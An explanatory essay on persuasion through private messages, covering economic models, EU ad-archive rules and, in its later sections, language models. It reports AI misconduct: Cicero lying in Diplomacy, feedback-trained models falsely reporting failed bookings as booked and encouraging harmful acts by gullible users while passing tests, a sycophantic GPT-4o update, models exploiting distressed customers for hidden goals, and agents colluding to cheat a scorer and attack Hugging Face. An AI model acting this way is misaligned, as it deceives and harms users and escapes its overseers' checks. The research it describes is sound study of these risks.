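People usually compare messages with friends and colleagues, and a sender who knows who talks to whom can plan for it. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, study a company that wants at least five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients initially think there is a 1/3 chance that the software is good, and each adopts it if he comes to think the chance is at least 1/2. The company commits in advance to a rule for writing private reports, and each client sees his own report and those of the clients he is connected to.

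| Who shares reports | Reports each client sees | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 93% |
| Four pairs, with one client left over | 2 (the ninth sees 1) | 89% |
| A circle, each client with two neighbours | 3 | 93% |
| Everybody | 9 | 67% |

Pairing clients hurts the company because two clients who see the same reports always make the same choice. To persuade exactly five clients, the company must persuade two pairs and the one unpaired client. If it always did this when the software was bad, the unpaired client would get a favourable report every time and would stop believing it. So the company sometimes persuades three pairs instead, which means lying to one more client than it needs to.

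Clients share more in the circle than in the pairs, yet the company loses nothing. Suppose the company wants to advise Client 5. It gives one digit each to Clients 4, 5 and 6, chosen so that the sum is even if Client 5 should adopt and odd if he shouldn't. Any two of the digits look random without the third. Client 5 sees all three, but Clients 4 and 6 can't see each other's. If the company does the same for every client, it can again advise each one privately.

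Whether the company can advise clients privately depends on whether one client sees everything that another sees. By the same method, it could do so even if each client saw seven of the nine reports, as long as no two saw the same seven. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi find similar effects in hierarchies and in populations divided into separate groups. When extra connections help the sender in this way, they also make receivers worse at judging what is good for them.

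However, this only works if the company knows exactly who talks to whom and the clients pass reports no further than it expects. It is also hard to imagine election adverts that work like digits in a sum. I read the result as a warning against assuming that more conversation always protects people, rather than as a description of real campaigns.

### When a message leaks

A sender usually doesn't know which receivers will share their messages. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a seller with three potential buyers, one easy to persuade, one cautious and one very sceptical. Under the best private scheme, the seller recommends a good product to all three. The seller recommends a bad product to the easily persuaded buyer every time, to the cautious buyer half the time and to the sceptic once in a thousand times.

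With a bad product, this earns the seller about 0.9 on average. If the sceptic shows the others his message, the average falls to about 0.002. His message nearly always advises against buying, so the others learn that the product is bad, because the seller would have recommended a good one to him. The candidate's scheme has the same weakness, because she never writes "0" in state 1.

The seller can protect its scheme against any single leak by sometimes advising buyers against a good product. Suppose it recommends a good product to each buyer only half the time, at random. A leaked "don't buy" then no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller must also cut how often it recommends bad products to a quarter of what it was, and it earns about 0.22 from them.

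The more leaks a seller guards against, the lower its payoff. If each additional buyer is worth more to the seller than the last, each further leak it guards against can halve the payoff. If each additional buyer is worth less, the payoff falls roughly in proportion to the number of leaks. In some cases, private messages lose all their advantage over public ones once the number of leaks reaches about the logarithm of the number of receivers.

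The seller can do better if it knows that one buyer, picked at random, will broadcast his message. It can tell the sceptic not to buy whatever the quality, so that his message reveals nothing. The seller then keeps about two thirds of its original payoff. The sceptic is worse off because he no longer gets useful advice even when the product is good.

### Why the number of contacts matters

In these models, the sender can reach everybody directly. In *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024), the sender gives a single message to a few people and relies on others to spread it. People pass it on only if it persuades them to do what the sender wants. Since only one message circulates, nobody can catch the sender contradicting itself.

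Some receivers are *believers*, who would support the sender if they heard nothing, and the rest are *sceptics*. The sender wants to inform only the sceptics, because believers who expect good news may lose faith when it doesn't arrive. But a message reaches many people only if it spreads through the largest connected part of the network, and the sender can't control who sees it there. If believers have at least as many contacts as sceptics, they are at least as likely to see a message that persuades both groups.

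A public message is then at least as good for the sender as one spread through the network, unless each additional supporter is worth less to the sender than the last. This remains true when people mostly talk to others who share their views. Spreading the message through the network is better for any sender if sceptics have far more contacts than believers. A sender who dislikes risk may also prefer the network, because a public message wins over either all the sceptics or none of them.

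In an election, the sender may be able to win over sceptics who don't hear bad news. Suppose believers put the probability of state 1 at 0.6 and sceptics put it at 0.4. The sender releases mildly bad news every time in state 0 and two thirds of the time in state 1. Believers who hear it lower their probability to 0.5, which leaves them exactly undecided. If they continue to support the sender, they pass the news on. Sceptics who hear it don't support the sender. A sceptic who hears nothing treats the silence as good news, especially if he has many contacts who would have told him. If the bad news had a 60% chance of reaching him whenever it was circulating, silence raises his probability of state 1 to 0.5.

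A well-connected sceptic can be easier to persuade than an isolated one. When 45% of voters are believers and the sender needs 51%, the network can give the sender a better chance than a public message only if at least 6% of all voters are sceptics with enough contacts.

### Publishing the adverts

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable public archive of their adverts. For each advert, the archive must show the content, who paid, when it ran, the main criteria for including or excluding people, and how many people it reached. Platforms must keep each entry available for a year after the advert last appears. The act also bans them from targeting adverts through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as people's religion, health or political opinions.

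Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, goes further. Most of it has applied since October 2025. Every political advert must carry a label showing who sponsored it, which election or vote it concerns, and whether it was targeted. A fuller notice gives details such as the amount spent. Online campaigns may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the people it concerns and those people explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising.

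In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would do the same. Both blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Existing archives have also had gaps. In May 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's archive left out required information, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over defects in X's archive.

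The withdrawals make it hard to tell how well the regulation prevents manipulation. A candidate can no longer buy adverts on Facebook, whether honest or contradictory. She can still use unpaid posts, private messaging groups and letters, which don't appear in a platform's advertising archive. If campaigns move to these channels, outsiders may be able to compare fewer messages than before.

An archive of all the candidate's letters also helps only if somebody reads it. If she can commit to a rule, she can lie to up to 67 voters before a "1" stops being persuasive, so she still gets her 51 votes if 16 of those 67 look up the other letters. A journalist who read the archive and reported the contradiction to everybody would do more to stop her than those 16 voters.

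The people an advert targets may be poor judges of it. A campaign that is not allowed to target an ethnic group directly can use proxies, such as interests that the group's members tend to share. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes a survey in which voters whose ethnicity matched the targeting were less likely to identify misinformation in the adverts or report them. It also describes an experiment in which adverts tailored to their audience performed up to 70% better than the best untailored ones, but says such effects are difficult to demonstrate. An archive of adverts at least lets people outside the target group see them.

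### Honest talk that needs privacy

Publication can also stop a sender from telling the truth, a case Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. For example, a mayor may be willing to tell a drug clinic's patients truthfully in private whether it will stay open, but not if she has to publish her answer and the neighbours would campaign against her. The patients are then worse off because they can't rely on what she publishes, and the neighbours learn no more than they did when the meeting was private.

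The EU's rules mostly avoid this drawback because they apply to advertising rather than conversations. A rule covering every message between politicians and citizens would be more likely to have it.

### How silence can reveal the truth

A third check is for receivers to believe only messages they can verify, which the sender can withhold but not fake. The candidate can't prove what she will do next year, but she may be able to show a signed contract for a bike lane.

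Suppose a laboratory gives every product a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The manufacturer can show buyers the certificate or say nothing, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no manufacturer showed a certificate, every product would sell for 3. Manufacturers with a 4 or a 5 would therefore show theirs. Buyers would then expect only a 2 from a silent manufacturer, so those with a 3 would show theirs too. The price without a certificate would fall to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also show theirs. Buyers would then know that a silent manufacturer has a 1.

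Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981. It requires buyers to assume that a silent manufacturer has something to hide, but doesn't require manufacturers to be honest.

The argument weakens if buyers don't know whether the manufacturer has a certificate at all. Suppose the laboratory has tested only half the products, and a manufacturer can't prove that its product is untested. Silence now comes from manufacturers of untested products, which are worth 3 on average, as well as from those hiding a 1 or a 2. Silent manufacturers as a group have products worth

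(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 2.57

on average. A manufacturer with a score of 3 still shows its certificate, but one with a score of 1 can sell for 2.57 by saying nothing. This comes at the expense of those whose products are untested. Even if the laboratory has tested 90% of products, manufacturers with a score of 1 stay silent and get 1.71.

Evidence can also be too coarse. If the laboratory certified only that a product scored 3 or more, manufacturers with a 5 could not distinguish themselves from those with a 3. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) identifies a class of games in which full disclosure is possible exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. Players in these games make their announcements in public, so everyone sees what each player does and does not certify.

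### Proof in front of two audiences

With cheap talk, a sender can sometimes be honest only in public, because each receiver's presence makes the message to the other credible. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, shows that this mutual discipline disappears when senders can prove their claims. Full disclosure may then be possible in private but not in public.

Mutual discipline disappears when the sender can prove its messages, because it no longer needs a joint meeting. If the candidate has a signed contract to keep the parking spaces, she can show it to the shopkeepers in private. If she doesn't show one, they conclude that she has none. In Farrell and Gibbons's model with two states, a sender with proof fails to disclose the state in private only if it wants the receiver to choose wrongly in both states. A sender that wants both receivers to choose wrongly in both states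 won't disclose the state in public either.

To see how publicity can prevent disclosure, take a company whose profits are either high or low, with even odds. A bank wants to lend to it only if profits are high, and a union wants to demand a raise only if they are high. The company would like the loan and no demand in both cases, and its audited accounts would prove its profits. As before, a receiver's wrong choice counts as zero:

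| Profits | Bank decides correctly | Union decides correctly | Both decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The company privately shows its accounts to the bank when profits are high and to the union when they are low. The bank takes silence to mean low profits, and the union takes it to mean high profits, so both learn the truth and the company gets −2.

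When disclosure is public, the company has to show its accounts to both the bank and the union or to neither. It would open them in both states only if silence led the bank to refuse the loan and the union to demand a raise. But the bank and the union have seen the same silence, so they should draw the same conclusion about profits. Koessler emphasises this condition. Suppose the bank lends if it thinks high profits are at least 40% likely, and the union demands a raise only if it thinks they are at least 60% likely. No single belief can then lead to both a refusal and a demand. If high and low profits are equally likely, the company says nothing, gets the loan and avoids the demand, so its payoff is 1 in both states.

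Koessler finds that whenever full disclosure is possible in private but not in public, the sender is better off communicating in public. A rule that made this company show the bank and the union the same documents would therefore benefit the company. The bank would lend to it when profits were low, and the union would miss the chance of a raise when profits were high.

### True adverts for voters who want opposite things

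A candidate can also mislead voters with adverts that contain no lies. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025), a challenger's policy is a number between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). All values are equally likely, and only he knows the true one. The existing policy is 0. The challenger may describe his policy by any range that includes it, so his statements can be vague but not false.

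Suppose a candidate needs the support of both left-wing and right-wing voters to win. Left-wing voters' ideal policy is −0.2 and right-wing voters' is 0.4, and each group's loss grows with the square of the policy's distance from its ideal. Left-wing voters then support him only if they expect his policy to be below 0 on average, and right-wing voters only if they expect it to be above 0. If he speaks publicly, both groups hear the same message and have the same expectation, so he can't win.

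In private, the candidate can tell left-wing voters whether his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. The average policy is −0.1 in the first range and 0.2 in the second, so each group is just willing to vote for him when told that his policy is in its range. He wins when his policy is in both ranges, which happens 30% of the time.

If his policy is 0.1, for example, both adverts are accurate, but left-wing voters have helped to replace a policy of 0 with one they like less. Unless his policy is exactly 0, he wins only with the support of a group that would have opposed him if it had known his policy. This is manipulation in the sense used here. If right-wing voters saw the other group's advert, they would learn that his policy was below 0 on average and would vote against him.

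The challenger's vagueness doesn't unravel as the manufacturers' silence did. A manufacturer with a high score gets a better price by proving it, but the challenger gains nothing by being more precise, because he already has the left-wing vote when he says his policy is "between −0.4 and 0.2". If his policy is 0.3, he can't truthfully send that advert, and voters treat any other vague claim with suspicion. Only the challenger advertises in Titova's model. She notes that earlier models with symmetric candidates did produce unravelling, whether their adverts were public or private.

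The challenger's chances improve when voters are further apart. If right-wing voters' ideal policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, he wins 34% of the time instead of 30%. Those voters are then less satisfied with the existing policy, so they accept a wider range of alternatives. But his winning policies shift left, to between −0.5 and about 0.18.

Titova argues that targeted adverts that were only cheap talk could not win such elections. This is consistent with Salcedo's result for the mayoral election because, in Titova's model, all voters with the same ideal policy get the same message, so a candidate can't lie to a random 51 of them.

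Titova recommends publishing all campaign adverts, which in her model would reduce the challenger's chance of winning this election from 30% to zero. Voters could still make mistakes if the adverts left things out, but sharing the same belief is enough for them to choose correctly as a group. Publication does little harm to a candidate who doesn't need voters from both sides. Titova shows that if left-wing voters who share the same ideal policy can decide the election alone, the challenger's best public advert gives him the same chance of winning as his best set of private ones.

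## Language models that treat users differently

A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, talks to each user separately, and no user sees what it told the others. A candidate for mayor would have to write separate letters to tell people different things in this way. Users who suspected that a model gave them worse advice than their neighbours would have to compare conversations to find out. Researchers have tested whether models single out people who are easy to influence, and have measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows something about the person it is talking to.

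### Private promises in Diplomacy

An early case comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate in private before submitting their moves and don't have to keep their promises, so their negotiations are cheap talk.

Meta built a system called Cicero to play Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combined a language model with planning and *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward. Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them and wrote messages that served its plans. In an online league, it scored over twice the human average.

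*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, argues that Cicero planned deceptions, broke deals and lied. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that they could attack. The promise was manipulation in the sense used here, because England would not have believed it after reading the messages to Germany. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It also posed as a human player with a girlfriend. The survey concludes that a system can learn to deceive even when its developers try to make it honest.

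Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, agree that Cicero wins but doubt that talking is the reason. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and human players, with more than 200 hours of human play in total. They compared each player's promises with the moves they then submitted, and collected players' plans before negotiation to see who changed their moves at someone else's suggestion. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

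Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 extra supply centres (the territories that count as points), which could easily have been due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

Cicero deceived less than people do, but people deceive each other a lot in this game, so these results don't show that it was honest. Games between copies of Cicero also can't show how its messages affected humans. Some of the promises it broke may have been honest when it made them, because its plans changed later. But a later change of plan can't explain the promise to England, which came after the agreement with Germany.

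Cicero wrote its messages to fit its planned moves, so whom it misled depended largely on the state of the board. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI sender would look for gullible people.

### Training on thumbs up

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or down. These ratings cost the company nothing, and training a model on them should make it more pleasant to use. But this training also rewards the model for giving bad advice when a user wants to hear it. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training on small models with simulated users.

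The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round of training, it talked to simulated users, and a language model playing those users rated its replies. The researchers picked out the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used them to adjust the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They repeated this with the adjusted model until the ratings stopped improving.

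At first, a model could get better ratings from every simulated user by behaving badly. Some users wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model told them about it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Other users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a question implied, even an extreme one. Two users with opposite opinions would both have felt confirmed, like the shopkeepers and cyclists who each got a letter promising what they wanted.

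In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, about a wish to take drugs or steal, for example. Some users were *gameable*, meaning that the model could get good ratings from them through harmful behaviour, in this case by encouraging them. A second language model had written a background for each user. It was told to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

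Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when users' backgrounds didn't suggest gullibility, so the model could also tell the two groups apart by other differences.

A simple calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose that a thumbs up is worth 1 and a thumbs down costs 1, and that gameable users approve only of encouragement and others only of sound advice:

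| How the model behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everybody sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages everybody | −0.96 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 1.00 |

The model gains only 0.04 per conversation by singling out the gameable users, but it loses nothing. In the earlier theory of sorting naive receivers, a sender could lose credibility with sophisticated receivers if they knew about the sorting. Here, the other 98% of users get good advice and rate only their own conversations, so their ratings don't reflect how the model treats the gameable users.

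### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on standard measures of toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

One reason is that the test questions came from outside the training conversations, so they may have lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. An average can also hide harm to a small group. If gameable users made up 2% of a test and a model gave harmful encouragement to 90% of them, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only 1.8 percentage points.

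The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the model's harmful behaviour didn't fall much. But its benchmark scores improved, so a company relying on those scores might have released it with more confidence.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the flight-booking conversations, the filter removed obvious lies about successful bookings, and the model stopped telling them. It instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to recognise. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

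When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write down its reasoning before replying to gameable users, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for them. It often also expressed a willingness to deceive them, supposedly for their own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the reasoning doesn't prove the model intended to manipulate anybody.

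No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such models and collecting ratings would have been very costly and perhaps unethical. They trained only on conversations of one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but these too are small by current standards.

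They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which seems a modest assumption. But the simulation may have made this minority unusually easy to recognise, because the two groups' backgrounds came from different instructions. Real people who would reward bad advice may be harder to recognise.

### An update that flattered everybody

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

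OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is that several changes that looked useful individually may together have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings and penalised it for thumbs-down ones. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

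The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

OpenAI's experience supports part of what Williams and colleagues found. The company trained a widely used model partly on ratings from real users, the model became too eager to please, and average scores didn't reveal the problem. But OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out a vulnerable minority. The sycophancy was obvious enough for the company to act within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, testers would have had less reason to worry, and the problem might have lasted longer.

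### Goals that customers never see

A business can give the chatbot on its website a goal, such as selling a particular product, in instructions that customers don't see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models pursue such goals with vulnerable customers.

In one of the researchers' 540 invented scenarios, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first asked each model for its advice up to 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept only scenarios where it clearly preferred one option. They then told it to get the customer to choose the other option. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now." Others asked the same question but said that money wasn't an issue. One model that had always recommended the refund told a customer who was short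 of money to take the voucher, and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Jiang and colleagues measured this by counting replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to accept what the business wanted. If the hidden goal raised the share of such replies from 1% to 21% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 11% for those who aren't, the targeting effect would be the extra 10 percentage points. Two other language models labelled the 619,600 replies, and human annotators checked a sample.

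Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Across the nine models that anyone can download and run, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more exposed than those who had family and friends. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were slightly less exposed than those who said they did.

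Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. Google's newest Gemini model in the test had targeting effects of 21.6 points for money worries and 19.4 for distress. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1-mini targeted vulnerable customers, while GPT-5.4-mini promoted the goal in 31% of replies but was less likely to use a shortage of money than a comfortable budget as a reason. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the goal. Developers can therefore prevent this behaviour, at least in the situations tested.

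The targeting effect shows that models adapt their arguments to a customer's weakness. It doesn't show that they give vulnerable customers bad recommendations more often, because a model could recommend the voucher just as often to rich customers, using different arguments. The scenarios also allowed only one reply and a choice between two options, and involved no real customers to persuade.

Other experiments have included real people. Jiang and colleagues describe one by Sabour and others (2026), in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Jiang and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants, as evidence that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how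 well it succeeds.

An observer who sees the conversation but not the instructions can detect some of this manipulation. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk, and it was right 79% of the time from the reply alone. General-purpose language models were right at most 62% of the time.

It was harder to tell whether a business had set the goal. When the instructions also told the model to hide its goal, the software did little better than guessing. It would pick the reply with a hidden goal over one without only 53% to 61% of the time. Training the software on examples of hidden goals raised this to 84% for models it hadn't seen before.

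### Does knowing the person make a message more persuasive?

A company or campaign might also give a model personal information about everyone it talks to. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants stated their opinion before and after the debate.

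GPT-4 with personal information about participants was more persuasive than human opponents without it. It raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%. This means that when GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

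The original article also concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew this conclusion because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The experiment was too small to rule out either no benefit or a more than doubling of the odds.

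*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. The researchers trained other models on personal data, including age and party, or used such data to choose the reply that seemed most likely to persuade the user.

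On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

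### What makes a good general message

The advantage of facts and evidence is clearer in a later study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people who had strong incentives to persuade, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All of them held text conversations with members of the public about British political issues. The effects below are relative to people who discussed something non-political:

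| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

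The AI was instructed to provide information, and with this approach it was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed with the position it argued for, compared with 3.7 points among those who were already more favourable.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

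However, among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A political campaign might also find it hard to arrange such conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes and were with people who had agreed to take part in a study.

### Why researchers disagree about personalisation

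Other experiments have found that personalisation has a larger effect. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies with 1,788 participants in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they respond to criticism by saying that they never concluded that personalisation doesn't work. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expected other experiments to find an effect.

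Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the information given to the model. Age and party poorly predict which argument will persuade a particular person, and a psychological profile may predict it better. Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less money than generic ones, and correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In a debate experiment from *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model with personal information changed opinions less than a simple one, although a version that combined personal information with statistics did better.

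The comparison is with a chatbot that has no personal data but can still respond to what the person writes. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a fixed message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what *extra* information adds, and would understate the total value of knowing the recipient.

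Current evidence suggests that using facts about a person makes a good general argument only slightly more persuasive in a political conversation. It may help more in advertising or when a model has a detailed profile of the person, but there is less evidence for those cases. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly used personalisation.

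A company may have reasons to personalise its model even if this hardly affects how persuasive the model is. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirk and others in which users preferred replies from models trained on user preferences. Such preferences also partly determine the ratings from which Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage gameable users.

### Choosing whom to persuade

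In these persuasion experiments, researchers assign the model a position and a person to argue with. The experiments measure how much the model gains by adapting its argument to that person, but not what it could gain by choosing the person, which is how Herley's scammer makes his money, or by promising different things to different people, as the mayoral candidate does.

Choosing recipients can matter even if personalising the message adds nothing. Suppose a sender could talk to any of 10,000 people, and the same message persuades 30% of a susceptible group of 1,000 and 5% of everybody else. With time for only 1,000 conversations, the sender persuades about 75 people if it chooses recipients at random, or 300 if it can find the susceptible group and talk only to them.

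A language model can hold all 10,000 conversations and would then persuade 750 people. Like Herley's scammer, it gains by being selective only if failures have a downside, such as complaints. If each failure loses a tenth of what a success gains, the model does best by talking only to the susceptible group.

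## Machine messages that people or other machines cannot read

If the candidate for mayor had to publish her letters, voters could compare them because they are in plain English. Publication may help less when machines write to each other. People may not know that the messages exist, or may see them without understanding them. Some messages affect only certain machines. Others contain text that a machine reads and a person overlooks. Each situation needs a different remedy, and not all of them involve a sender trying to influence somebody.

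### A message board that nobody was watching

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known flaws in software. An *agent* here is a language model that can run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

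From 8 to 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents had good reason to believe each other, since a general way of cheating the scorer would have helped all of them. Some agents acted as recruiters and chose their audience by looking for others with little budget left. They pressed these agents to run experiments that could ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but would teach the group something. METR does not report that the recruiters hid their aims, so this was not manipulation in the sense used here.

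The investigators could understand most of the messages, which were in clipped but recognisable English, and the reasoning that individual agents had written down. The difficulty was the quantity. At one minute each, 70,000 messages would take one person 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read. There were also about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

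People could understand this message board without breaking a code, but someone had to know it existed and have the means to read it before 700 agents had joined an attack.

### Codes that learning agents invent

Agents can also develop messages that mean nothing to people. In experiments on *emergent communication*, researchers train two programs to complete a task together. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), the programs start with random settings and no list of words. One program might see a picture and send a few symbols, which the other has to act on. Training makes both programs more likely to repeat whatever worked, so the symbols gradually become useful for the task.

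Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied communication between two agents that want different things. The agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other. They took turns proposing a division, and each could accept the other's proposal. If they ran out of turns, neither got anything. In some versions, an agent could see the other's proposals. In others, it saw only a string of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk.

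Some agents earned only the value of their own items, and others earned the combined value of both agents' items. The table shows how much of the highest possible combined value they achieved:

| What the agents could send | Each earns its own value | Both earn the combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 87% | 92% |

Symbols did not help the self-interested agents. They mostly repeated the same symbol, and one agent or the other took all the items. Visible proposals helped because a proposal committed the agent that made it.

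Agents that shared their earnings made good use of the symbols. In one game, the first agent sent six 3s, the second replied "6 6 6 4 7 4", and the first sent six 3s again. Neither could see the other's proposals. The first agent then gave up its claim to the only strawberry, which was worth 9 to it and 10 to its partner, and so proposed the best possible division. A person reading the symbols could not tell how they led to this proposal.

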